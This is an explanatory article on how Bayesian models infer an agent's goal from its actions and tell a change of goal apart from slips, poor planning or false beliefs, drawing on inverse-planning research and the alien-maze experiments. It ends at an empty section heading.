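# Telling a change of goal from noise, poor planning or a false belief

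## One change of direction, four explanations

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Psychologists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of it, partly to explain how people do it and partly so that robots and software can do it too. Each model has an *agent*, who acts, and an *observer*, who watches and infers the agent's mental state. The observer can easily infer the goal while the agent heads straight for it, but a change of direction is harder to interpret because it can have very different causes.

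*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns, and starts running the other way. It offers three possible explanations. She may be taking an erratic path to the place she was going all along. She may have changed her mind. Or she may have finished an errand the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next thing.

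Later models allow for more kinds of mistake, and together they suggest four explanations. Suppose the woman was on her way to the railway station. She may have a *new goal*, having decided to visit a friend instead. She may have made a *slip*, an action she did not intend, such as walking past the station entrance while distracted. She may have had a *poor plan*. She knew she needed her ticket, but she didn't think that far ahead and left it on the kitchen table. Or she may have acted on the *false belief* that the entrance on this street was open, and now that she has seen the shutters down, she is running to the other one.

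Of the four explanations, only a new goal involves a change in what the woman wants. If she overshot the entrance, forgot her ticket or believed a closed door was open, she still wants to reach the station, and turning around is a sensible response to her earlier mistake. A woman who meant from the start to post a letter and then go home has one goal with two stops, so her errand needs no separate explanation. The observer's list of possible goals was too short to include it.

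### Why it matters which one is right

First, the four explanations lead to different predictions about what the woman will do next. If she has a new goal, she will keep going, away from the station. If she overshot, she will run back a few metres and go in. If she forgot her ticket, she will go home and then come back down the same street. If she found the entrance closed, she will go round the block to the same platform. Her path so far sometimes hints at which to expect. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, an observer might put it down to a mistaken action. If they get to the bus stop first, a mistaken plan seems more likely.

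The explanation matters more to anyone who wants to help, because the right help under one explanation can be useless or harmful under another. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot on a building site that mixes cement and fetches materials for a mason laying bricks. Rain stops the outdoor work, and the mason goes inside to put up drywall. The site is too noisy for anyone to tell the robot about the change, and mixing more mortar is now counter-productive. The right response to a new goal is to drop the old one, and the robot that Ghose and colleagues built does this when no goal on its list fits any of the sets of past actions it is tracking. But if the mason had only picked up a drywall screw by mistake, a robot that stopped helping with the bricks would have withdrawn help the mason still needed.

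A person who slips still has the same goal and may need help reaching it, and very young children seem to understand this. *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2009) reviews experiments in which an adult either drops a pen by accident or throws it down on purpose. Infants begin to fetch things an adult has dropped from about 14 months. The Psychologist reported that in one of the experiments, 18-month-olds rarely helped when the researcher had deliberately thrown the object down. The object ends up on the floor either way, so the infants must have been responding to something about how it got there.

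If the woman's plan is poor, a helper can supply the missing step, ideally before she reaches the corner. To do that, the helper must know where she is going even though her present actions won't get her there. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) designed the model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* with this sort of help in mind. They point out that methods that assume every goal is achievable cannot infer what an agent wanted once its plan has irreversibly failed.

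False beliefs are harder to respond to, because a person who holds one may ask for the wrong thing. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer whose program stops with an error about a missing module. The programmer concludes that a package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different software environment, so reinstalling doesn't help and the programmer needs to switch environments. In the real coding sessions studied, about 47% of users' instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the task, and the AI agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes requests that merely left something out, so it is not a rate of false belief.

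Not every false belief needs correcting. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests robots in simulated homes and counts an intervention as right only if the mistake is getting in the person's way. If David is wrong about where the apple is but isn't looking for it, the robot should keep quiet. Once he goes looking and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the refrigerator. The paper's proposed system reached a precise intervention rate of only about 37%, and vision-language models used on their own stayed below about 12%.

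The evidence that infants also take false beliefs into account is less clear than it once seemed. *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which an adult put a toy in one of two boxes and someone then moved it to the other. When the adult came back and struggled with the empty box, 18-month-olds who knew that the adult had missed the move tended to open the box with the toy in it. If the adult had watched the move, the infants more often went to the empty box. Other groups have at least partly replicated the result. But infants also opened the toy's box when the adult tugged at a third box that had always been empty, which the adult's false belief doesn't explain, so they may have been tracking only the adult's goal.

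Learning from someone raises the same problem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats every departure from good planning as random error could predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what this person values. An observer who wants to learn about the world from an agent needs to work out what the agent knows as well as its goal. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, give the example of following a friend to find a good restaurant, which works only if the friend is hungry and knows a good restaurant.

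### States, costs and choices

Most of these models describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *state* is a full description of everything relevant at one moment. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, where small circles moved through mazes on a grid, the state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. In the mazes, the agent can step in one of eight directions or stay put. Each action has a *cost*. A straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and staying put also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving. An MDP also includes the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Moves in the mazes always succeed, but in golf, another example from Baker and colleagues, the same shot can land the ball in many places.

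A *goal* is a state of the world that the agent is trying to bring about, and it incurs no further costs once it gets there. A *belief* is the agent's estimate of the state. Modellers usually write it as a probability for each possible state, so the agent can be unsure as well as wrong. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the optimal policy, the agent always takes the action with the lowest expected cost from the current state to the goal.

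Nobody acts optimally all the time, so the models need a rule for errors. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action))

Here Q is the value of an action, defined as the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action first and plans well afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each action is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all available actions. β is the agent's *determinism*. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches always taking the best action. If the expected cost of one action is one unit higher than that of another, an agent with β = 1 picks the lower-cost action about 2.7 times as often as the other, and an agent with β = 3 picks it about 20 times as often.

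Under *Boltzmann noise*, the further an error would set a person back, the rarer it is, and each error is independent of the one before, given the state and the goal. This describes stumbling fairly well, but it is a poor description of a person who keeps walking confidently towards a closed entrance until they see the shutters.

### From actions back to goals

Planning runs from a goal to actions. *Inverse planning* runs the other way: the observer asks which goals would have led a planning agent to act like this. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

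P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the *prior*, how probable the observer thought each goal was before seeing anything. The term before it is the *likelihood*, how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. With a fixed goal and known states, the likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the individual steps. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the observer has seen the actions. To predict what the agent will do next, the observer works out what the agent would do under each goal and averages these predictions, weighting each by that goal's posterior.

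This simple calculation can only compare explanations that the model includes. In the simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested, the agent has one fixed destination and full knowledge of its surroundings. Under that model, the only explanation for why the woman in the street turned is a low β, which means that her choices of movement are unusually noisy. However far she runs, we can't use the model to infer that she changed her mind, because it doesn't include that possibility.

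### A slot for each explanation

The remedy is a model with a separate variable for each thing that might have gone wrong or changed. Such a model is *generative*, meaning that it describes step by step how the behaviour comes about. At each time t, four things happen in order:

- Goal: P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁). The agent keeps its previous goal, or with a small *switch probability* h takes up another.
- Belief: P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ). The agent updates its picture of the world with whatever it can see in the current state.
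- Plan: P(pₜ | pₜ₋₁, bₜ, gₜ). The agent continues its existing plan or makes a new one, using its current goal and its current belief.
- Action: P(aₜ | pₜ). The plan leaves the agent with an estimate of what each action will cost in the end, and the Boltzmann rule turns those estimates into a choice.

The world then moves to its next state and the cycle repeats. If the belief is accurate and the plan extends to the goal, the estimated costs equal the true costs, and the action slot reduces to the Boltzmann rule given above.

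The slots come from different papers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put an explicit plan between goal and action. Their agent is a *bounded planner*, which searches only a limited way ahead, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. Alanqary and colleagues keep that plan and also let the goal vary over time, though for a narrower purpose than modelling a change of mind. In their model, an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" may briefly aim for "paer" and then correct itself. They also treat slips differently, as a fixed small chance of doing something other than the planned action, so a serious slip is as likely as a minor one. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) provides the belief slot. Its agent searches for keys hidden in boxes, and when it finds a box empty, it rules out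 every possibility in which the key was there. Baker and colleagues had sketched a belief variable in 2009 but left it for later work, partly because exact planning under uncertainty is computationally intractable.

To invert the whole model, the observer applies Bayes' rule to all the hidden variables at once:

P(goals, beliefs, plans | actions, states) ∝ P(g₀) × P(b₀) × the product over t of P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) × P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ) × P(pₜ | pₜ₋₁, bₜ, gₜ) × P(aₜ | pₜ)

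Written this way, the four explanations differ in which factor is improbable. A new goal introduces the small factor h. A slip requires an action that is unlikely under the plan. A poor plan requires a search that stopped too early. For a false belief, the improbable factor is usually P(b₀), the probability that the agent started with that belief. The observer's verdict depends on which of these is least improbable, and therefore on values the observer must supply beforehand.

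### The corridor

The comparison is easier to follow in a smaller case than the street, a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 12. Goal A is at the left end, position 0, and goal B is at the right end, position 12. The agent starts in the middle, at 6, and the observer has no reason yet to favour either goal. Every step moves the agent one position left or right, costs 1 and always succeeds. The agent takes four steps towards B, to position 10, and then three steps back towards A, to 7.

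In the bare corridor, a slip or a new goal can explain the change of direction. A poor plan or a false belief requires something the agent can get wrong, so for those two explanations the corridor also has a locked door at position 11 and a key beside A. The agent must be in the position next to the door to see that it is locked.

| Explanation | Slot it alters | What happened in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
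| New goal | Goal | The agent wanted B for four steps and has wanted A since. |
| Slip | Action | The agent wanted B throughout and the last three steps were errors, or it wanted A throughout and the first four were. |
| Poor plan | Plan | The agent wants B and knew about the lock, but set off without thinking as far as the key. It is now going back for it. |
| False belief | Belief | The agent wants B and thought the door was open. At position 10 it saw the lock, and it is now going for the key. |

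The poor planner and the agent with the false belief have the same goal, lack the same key and make the same seven moves. They differ in whether they knew about the lock when they set out, but the observer cannot tell this from the path.

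## Random error or a new goal

In the corridor without the door and the key, an agent that takes four steps towards B and then three steps back has either made errors or changed its goal. To choose between these explanations, the observer has to weigh how often this agent makes errors against how often it changes its goal. Baker and colleagues expressed this choice as competing models and compared them with the judgements of people watching circles move through mazes.

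### Three models and a shortcut

The three models share the planner and the Boltzmann noise described above. They differ in what a goal can be.

In model M1, the agent has one fixed destination, so any detour has to be noise. With a high β, M1 fits very well when the agent takes the shortest route and very badly when it doubles back. With a low β, M1 fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

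In M2, the goal can change after any action with probability h. If h is 0, M2 is identical to M1, and the agent's first step counts as much as its latest when inferring its current goal. The higher h is, the less the early steps count, because the agent may have had a different goal when it took them.

In M3 the agent keeps one final goal but may have a *subgoal*, a place it means to visit on the way. The woman with the letter is an example. M3 adds a parameter κ (kappa), the prior probability of a subgoal. In the formal version, in Baker's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), the agent has probability κ of picking a subgoal at random from all the squares in the maze. After each subgoal it has the same probability of picking another, and when it stops adding subgoals it picks its final destination. For the experiments, Baker and colleagues allowed one subgoal at most.

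They also tested a much simpler rule, H, in which an observer looks only at the agent's last move and assumes that the agent is probably heading for whatever it moved towards. H is an extreme case of M2 in which the agent draws a new goal at random before every step, so its earlier moves are irrelevant. If H matched people's judgements as well as M2 did, there would be little reason to think that people take the whole path into account.

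### Updating the goal after each step

An observer using M2 starts each round with a probability for every goal and does three things:

1. *Predict a possible switch.* Before the agent moves again, some probability passes from each goal to the others. With two goals, the probability of B becomes (1 − h) × P(B) + h × P(A).
2. *Weight by the new action.* The observer multiplies each goal's probability by the Boltzmann probability of the new action under that goal.
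3. *Normalise.* The observer divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

As a single formula, with the sum running over all the goals the agent might have had one step earlier:

P(gₜ | a₁…aₜ) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ) × Σ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) × P(gₜ₋₁ | a₁…aₜ₋₁)

In the corridor with β = 2 and h = 0.05, the observer gives B a probability of 99.9% after four steps towards B. The prediction step lowers this to 94.9%. Then the agent steps left, which has a probability of 98.2% if it wants A and 1.8% if it wants B. Weighting by these probabilities and normalising gives A 75% and B 25%. A second step left raises A to 99%.

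The prediction step matters so much because it stops the observer from becoming too sure. However long the agent has walked towards B, the probability of B before each update never exceeds 95%. M1 has no such limit. With β = 2, four steps towards B give an M1 observer odds of about 9 million to 1 for B, and after three steps back the odds are still 55 to 1. In this corridor, M1's odds depend only on the net number of steps towards B, so M1 still favours B when the agent is one step closer to it than at the start.

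People also revise their view of the past. Once the agent has walked back to position 7, an observer may want to know what it was after when it first turned. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier account of the same research, set out the calculation for this. It adds a backward pass, which starts at the last action, aₙ, and works towards the beginning. For each goal the agent might have had at time t, the observer computes how probable the rest of the path would be:

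P(aₜ₊₁…aₙ | gₜ) = Σ P(gₜ₊₁ | gₜ) × P(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁) × P(aₜ₊₂…aₙ | gₜ₊₁)

The sum runs over the goals the agent might have had at the next step. The observer multiplies this quantity by the forward probability of the same goal and normalises. In the corridor, seeing two more steps raises the observer's probability that the agent wanted A at the first step back from 75% to 98%. The observer still puts the probability that the agent wanted B one step earlier at 98%. M1 can't produce both answers because it has only one goal for the whole path.

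### How many steps back are enough?

A shorter calculation, comparing only two histories, shows what the conclusion depends on. Either the agent wanted B throughout and its last k steps were errors, or it wanted B for the first four steps and switched to A at the turn.

For an agent that wants B, a step in the wrong direction costs two extra steps, one to make it and one to undo it. By the Boltzmann rule, such a step is exp(2β) times less probable than a step in the right direction. For an agent that wants A, the probabilities are the other way round. Each step back is therefore exp(2β) times as probable after a switch as it is without one. The two histories agree about everything before the turn. Their priors differ only at the turn itself, where one has a factor of h and the other a factor of 1 − h. The odds of a switch at the turn against a fixed goal B are therefore

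[h / (1 − h)] × exp(2βk)

With h = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Steps back (k) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 1 for noise | 2.6 to 1 for noise | 2.9 to 1 for a switch |
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 for noise | 2.9 to 1 for a switch | 157 to 1 for a switch |
| 3 | about even | 21 to 1 for a switch | about 8,600 to 1 for a switch |

For a single step back (k = 1), the formula favours a switch if the agent changes goals more often than it makes errors. A careful agent with β = 2 steps the wrong way about once in 55 steps, which is less often than it switches goals (once in 20), so a switch is the better explanation. An erratic agent with β = 0.5 steps the wrong way more than once in four steps, so noise is the better explanation.

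The formula leaves out some histories that the full update includes. The agent might have switched goals before it turned, or it might have wanted A from the start and made its errors early. These histories hardly matter at β = 2, but they do at β = 0.5. After three steps back at β = 0.5, the full update gives A a probability of 70%, while the formula alone gives about even odds.

The formula also simplifies the cost of a wrong step by assuming that the agent walks perfectly after an error. In the version that Baker formalises, the agent's estimate of the cost includes its own future errors. At β = 0.5, a wrong step in the corridor then costs about three extra steps, because the agent expects to make errors on the way back too, and the odds become even after about two steps instead of three. At β = 2, the difference is negligible.

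Two further assumptions make the corridor an easy case. The first is that the goals lie at opposite ends, so every step towards one is evidence against the other. In a street or a maze, many steps serve several destinations equally well. The second is that errors are independent. Someone who walks past the station entrance while distracted may take ten steps in the wrong direction because of a single lapse, but the formula counts these as ten separate errors, which makes a new goal look almost certain.

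### Misjudging the agent

An observer rarely knows β or h. Suppose the agent wants B the whole time but is erratic, with a true β of 0.5, while the observer believes that β is 2. About 27% of the agent's steps go the wrong way. After a steady run towards B, one such step raises the observer's probability that the goal is A to 75%, even though the goal hasn't changed. If the agent then steps towards B again, the probability of B goes back up to 95%. A robot that acted on each of these estimates would keep dropping the task and picking it up again.

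The opposite mistake leads to missed switches. If a careful agent has changed its goal, an observer who believes that β is 0.5 will still favour B after two steps back. If A is close, the agent may reach it before the observer notices the change.

A wrong value of h has a different effect from a wrong β, because h enters the formula once and β enters it at every step. With β = 2 and h = 0.001, a single step back still favours noise by 18 to 1, but a second favours a switch by 3 to 1. An observer who is too reluctant to believe in switches therefore detects one only a step late. If the observer also thinks the agent is erratic, with β = 0.5, it takes seven steps back to reach even odds. If h is too high, the observer mistakes random errors for changes of goal.

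*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared low and high guesses of β in robots that learn what a person values from demonstrations, comparisons and occasions when the person stops the robot. Overestimating β made a robot too confident in its data and prone to treating mistakes as preferences. A low β protected against this and still worked well when the person made no mistakes. But the person in that analysis had one fixed set of preferences. When goals can change, an observer using a low β takes longer to notice a real switch, because it discounts each step as possible noise.

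The observer can also try to learn these quantities. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) follows a moving target whose goal may switch, and updates an intention parameter that an earlier method had held fixed. Instead of using a constant h, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) learns from many recorded paths when switches tend to happen. The robot designed by Ghose and colleagues instead checks whether the actions it has seen all appear, possibly in a different order, in a known way of pursuing a goal. Because the test is yes-or-no, an action that fits no known way of reaching a goal counts fully against that goal, even if it is a common mistake.

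### What people conclude while they watch

Baker and colleagues' Experiment 1 tested which of the models comes closest to human judgement. It used 99 short animations of a circle moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, leaving a trail so that participants didn't have to remember its path. The researchers told sixteen people from the MIT subject pool that the circles were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, and that aliens could not pass through walls but could use gaps. Goal A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, while C appeared in one of four places. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived. The participants then chose the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale, from equally likely to extremely unlikely.

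The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities, averaged them across participants and correlated them with each model's predictions. To keep the more flexible models from having an unfair advantage, they repeatedly fitted each model to a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average correlations for this experiment and the two later ones.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal now | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: next route |
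|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, M1 did best with β = 0.5, and M2 with β = 2.0. The participants saw the same aliens either way, so the low value reflects a weakness of M1 rather than erratic-looking aliens. The corridor example shows why M1 needs a low β. After four steps towards B and three back, M1 with β = 2 gives odds of 55 to 1 for B, though most people would probably say A. With β = 0.5, the odds still favour B, but only by 2.7 to 1. M2 allows the goal to change, so it can explain a turn without treating it as an error. It can therefore use a higher β, which assumes that the agent mostly walks towards its goal.

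H came close because in most of the animations the alien's last move was a good guide to its goal, as when it walked straight towards A. The models disagree mainly when there is a gap in the wall, and Baker and colleagues looked at those cases separately. Suppose the alien goes round the wall although it could have gone through the gap. By the tenth step its latest moves fit A and B equally well, so under H the two goals are about equally likely, but the participants rated A almost twice as likely as B. Several steps later, they were evidently still taking into account that an alien on its way to B would have taken the short cut.

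In some animations the alien's next step was then clearly towards B, and the participants changed their minds at once. M1 still rated A as more likely because of all the earlier evidence. Only M2 matched people well on both occasions, since it keeps past evidence but lets strong new evidence override it. H was far off only in these few animations, so they are stronger evidence for M2 than its overall lead of 0.97 to 0.96, although that lead was also statistically significant (p = 0.032).

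The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often people expect goals to change. The best fit had a switch parameter of 0.25, but Baker reports that M2's correlation stayed above 0.9 for every combination of values tested. The switch parameter is the probability that the agent draws a new goal at random, and with three goals, one draw in three returns the goal it already had. The probability of a real change, h, is therefore about 0.17 per step. Over a path of a dozen moves, that would mean about two changes of goal, which seems like a lot for a walk across a room.

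The participants may have been wrong about the aliens' goals. The researchers drew each path by first choosing a destination and then deciding whether the alien would go round the wall or through the gap. So every alien had one destination from the beginning, and some took an inefficient route to it. M2 explains several of those routes mainly as changes of goal, and people's ratings followed the same pattern. The correlations measure how closely a model's inferences match people's ratings, so they can't show that either is correct about the goal.

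### Judging an earlier moment

In Experiment 2, a new group of 16 people completed 95 trials. They watched each path up to the last point shown in Experiment 1, then rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point, marked with a red cross. M1 and M3 did badly because both assume a single final goal for the whole path, so their predictions stayed the same wherever the cross was, while participants' ratings changed. M3 had scored 0.93 in Experiment 1 because it can account for a turn as the point where the alien reached an intermediate goal. In Experiment 2 it scored 0.58, hardly better than M1.

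The best-fitting parameter values also changed. For M2, β fell from 2.0 to 0.5 and the switch parameter rose from 0.25 to 0.65, which corresponds to an h of about 0.43. Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had told this group that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have made the aliens seem more erratic. Judging the past may also be harder, and when people are less sure of their answers, the effect on the fit is similar to that of watching a noisier agent. Finally, asking about the alien's goal at one particular moment may suggest that it had a different goal at another.

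Taken literally, an h of 0.43 means that an alien changes its goal nearly five times in a dozen moves. The participants are unlikely to have believed this. A high switch parameter also makes the moves right next to the cross count for much more than the rest of the path. The participants may have judged the marked point mostly from what the alien was doing there, without working out what its later moves implied. Consistent with this, the Experiment 2 ratings in the 2007 paper had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings at the same points in Experiment 1, which came from people who had not yet seen how the path continued. M2 has no separate variable for observers who make little use of later evidence, so it could only represent them with a high h. The rise from 0.25 to 0.65 is therefore poor evidence that people believe in more changes of mind when they look back.

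### An errand or a change of mind

M2 and M3 can both explain a turn as something other than an error, and a single path may not be enough to tell which explanation is right. The agent in the corridor might have gone to position 10 to drop something off on its way to A. If κ is 0.5 and the subgoal is equally likely to be any of the 13 positions, the prior probability of an errand at position 10 is 0.5/13, or about 0.038. The agent has six opportunities to switch goals during its seven moves, and the probability that it switches only at the turn is h(1 − h)⁵, which is about 0.039 for h = 0.05. All seven steps go in the right direction under either explanation, so they don't help the observer decide between them.

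A second trip helps the observer tell a regular errand from a change of mind. Suppose the agent starts from position 6 again the next day and makes the same seven moves. If it has a regular errand at position 10, the observer should expect this. If it changed its mind the first time, it must have set out for B again and changed its mind again at the same place, which has a probability of about 0.02. The odds are now about 50 to 1 in favor of the errand.

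Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a small detour on the walk home from work. The detour could be random, or the person could be stopping at the market. If they make the same detour regularly, a stop is more likely. If they sometimes start from the doctor's office and still pass the same spot, however far out of the way it is, they almost certainly mean to go there.

A long enough list of subgoals can fit any path perfectly. The prior guards against this because any particular subgoal is improbable before the observer has seen anything. In the corridor, an errand at a given position starts out one-thirteenth as probable as no errand. It becomes the more probable explanation only if it makes sense of enough steps that would otherwise look like errors. One such step is enough if β is 2, but it takes three if β is 0.5. The choice between an errand and no errand therefore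 also depends on how erratic the observer thinks the agent is.

Experiment 3 tested whether people reason in this way. Twenty-three participants watched an alien travel to a visible goal, an orange triangle, and then saw two routes that the same alien might take from a different starting point. One went straight to the triangle and the other made a detour through the suspected subgoal. The participants rated which route was more likely after each example, four times for each alien. Across eight conditions, the researchers varied how direct the example paths were, whether a wall was in the way, and how far the suspected subgoal was from the triangle.

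People expected the detour when the alien had already gone out of its way without needing to. They were more confident when the detour was longer, and with each new path through the same square. When a wall explained the bend in the path, or when the paths shared no midpoint, they expected the alien to go straight to the triangle. M3's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with these judgements. M1 always predicts the direct route, so its predictions had no relation to the ratings. Baker and colleagues extended M2 so that it could learn how often an alien pursued the subgoal and the triangle, but its correlation was only 0.54. It could learn that the alien spends half its time heading for each, but not that the subgoal comes first.

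M2 did best in two experiments and M3 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because people infer the kind of goal, as well as the goal itself, from everything they have seen. To check, they calculated how probable each experiment's whole set of paths was under each model. The first two sets were most probable under M2 and the third under M3, the same models that had best matched people in those experiments. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers worked it out afterwards, and no participant saw one set of paths and then had to interpret another.

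Participants rated destinations and routes, but did not have to say whether an alien had made a random error or changed its goal. The case for goal switches rests on which model reproduces their average ratings. Participants also knew from the start that the circles were agents with goals, and in the first two experiments they could see all the possible goals marked with letters.

The aliens' moves always worked, they could recover from any mistake, and they never needed much foresight to find a good route, so the experiments couldn't show how people judge a planner who looks only a little way ahead. The models also assume that every alien knew the whole maze, including the gap in the wall. An alien that hadn't noticed the gap would go round the wall on its way to B, and an observer using M1, M2 or M3 would count the detour as evidence for A.

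## Plans that fail or fall short

A maze with locked doors and keys requires foresight, unlike the aliens' mazes, and an agent that hasn't planned far enough ahead can walk confidently in the wrong direction. Boltzmann noise is a poor model of this kind of mistake.

### Why a bad plan looks like a run of slips

Calculating the Q values in the Boltzmann rule requires solving the whole problem first, including the doors and keys. So the rule describes an agent that knows the best route but sometimes fails to take it. A poor planner does what it intends but doesn't know the best route.

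In the corridor with the locked door, an observer can fail to infer the goal behind a failed plan. Suppose the key is at position 1, next to A, and the observer knows about the lock. From position 6, an agent has to go left under either goal, to reach A or to fetch the key for B. Each of the four steps from 6 to 10 is therefore an error that adds two steps to the route, and with β = 2 the chance of four such errors in a row is about 1 in 10 million. The steps back are correct under either goal. The observer therefore still gives A and B even odds, although most people who saw someone walk up to a locked door would say they wanted whatever was behind it. If the observer's list also had a goal C at position 10, the result would be worse, because after the four steps to the door the observer would favour C by about 9 million to 1.

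Part of the trouble is that the Boltzmann model treats errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. Given the person's destination, a Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it doesn't use earlier errors to predict later ones. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential rule to whole policies rather than single paths, so that four days on route A become evidence of a habit. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, this predicted people's actions far more accurately than Boltzmann noise did. But it only captures the consistency of people's errors and doesn't explain them, and in these experiments the observer already knew the person's goal.

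Giving the standard model more parameters doesn't always help. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice on the road. They fitted the driver's behaviour with *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. The method could adjust noise, the discount on future rewards, and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to arrive. It also largely avoided the second of two ice patches, while the original had visited both about equally often. The researchers chose this scenario to show that the problem can occur, so the result is little evidence of how common it is.

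### Planning on a budget

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues moved the error from the action to the planning. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. *Draw a budget.* The agent draws a random number η (eta), the most states it will examine before it stops thinking. The number comes from a negative binomial distribution, which describes a planner that may give up after each state it examines. With the settings in most of the experiments, the average budget is 38 states. Very short and very long searches are both unlikely.
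2. *Search.* The agent runs a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm that always examines the most promising state next.
3. *Act.* When the budget runs out, the agent takes the path to the last state it selected and follows it exactly.
4. *Replan.* When the path ends, or something happens that the plan didn't anticipate, the agent draws a new budget and searches again.

In step 2, the agent scores each state s by f(s) = c(s) + h(s). Here c is the cost of getting to the state and h is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. (This h has nothing to do with the switch probability.) In a maze, the guess can be the distance in a grid without any doors. The agent then picks the next state to examine at random, with a preference for low scores:

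P(examine s next) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, but the randomness now affects what the agent thinks about. With a low γ (gamma), the agent nearly always examines the best-looking state next.

In the corridor, suppose the agent wants B and draws a budget of four. Position 7 has a score of 6 (one step taken plus five to go), and position 5 has a score of 8. With γ = 0.1, the search picks position 7 almost every time, then 8, 9 and 10, where the budget runs out. The agent walks straight to position 10 and has to search again. Since the door is locked, it can only go left. An agent with a budget of 25 would have found the whole route, including the key, and gone left from the start.

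The model's agent doesn't learn from a failed attempt, so it can repeat a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make twice. If the second budget is also four, the agent goes back only as far as position 6, and a third short search sends it to the door again.

### Working back to the goal

The bounded planner has far too many possible plans for an observer to list, and it may have replanned at any point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address this difficulty with an algorithm called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), which tracks a limited number of guesses. Each guess, or *particle*, consists of a goal and the partial plans the agent might have made so far to reach it. For example, one particle might be that the agent wants B and has planned as far as position 10.

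At each time step, SIPS checks whether each particle's plan covers the next move and, if it doesn't, runs the bounded planner to extend it. SIPS then compares the state the particle predicts with the observed state and raises or lowers the particle's weight accordingly. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal, divided by the total weight of all particles. Because agents follow their plans exactly, a particle with a wrong guess soon predicts the wrong position and loses most of its weight, so SIPS can change its conclusion sharply after one or two revealing moves.

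With few particles, SIPS can discard the right answer early, because when a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops low-weight ones. It can then repair a particle by giving it a new goal, favouring goals near the agent's current position, or by going back to about when the particle's prediction went wrong and replanning from there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed these repairs for badly flawed and failed plans, but found them hard to tune and left them out of their main accuracy tests.

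When a particle gets a new goal, the observer is revising a guess about the agent's goal. In this model the agent never changes its goal and always acts as planned. SIPS can therefore account for a change of direction only through planning, just as M1 can account for one only through noise.

An observer could combine the bounded planner with a switch probability. In the corridor without the door, three steps back at β = 2 made A more than 99% probable. With the door and the key, and h = 0.05, this observer still gives B a probability of about 86% after the same three steps. The steps are no evidence against B, because an agent that wants B has to go left too. The probability of B falls only because the observer allows for a switch at every step.

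### Results against Bayesian IRL

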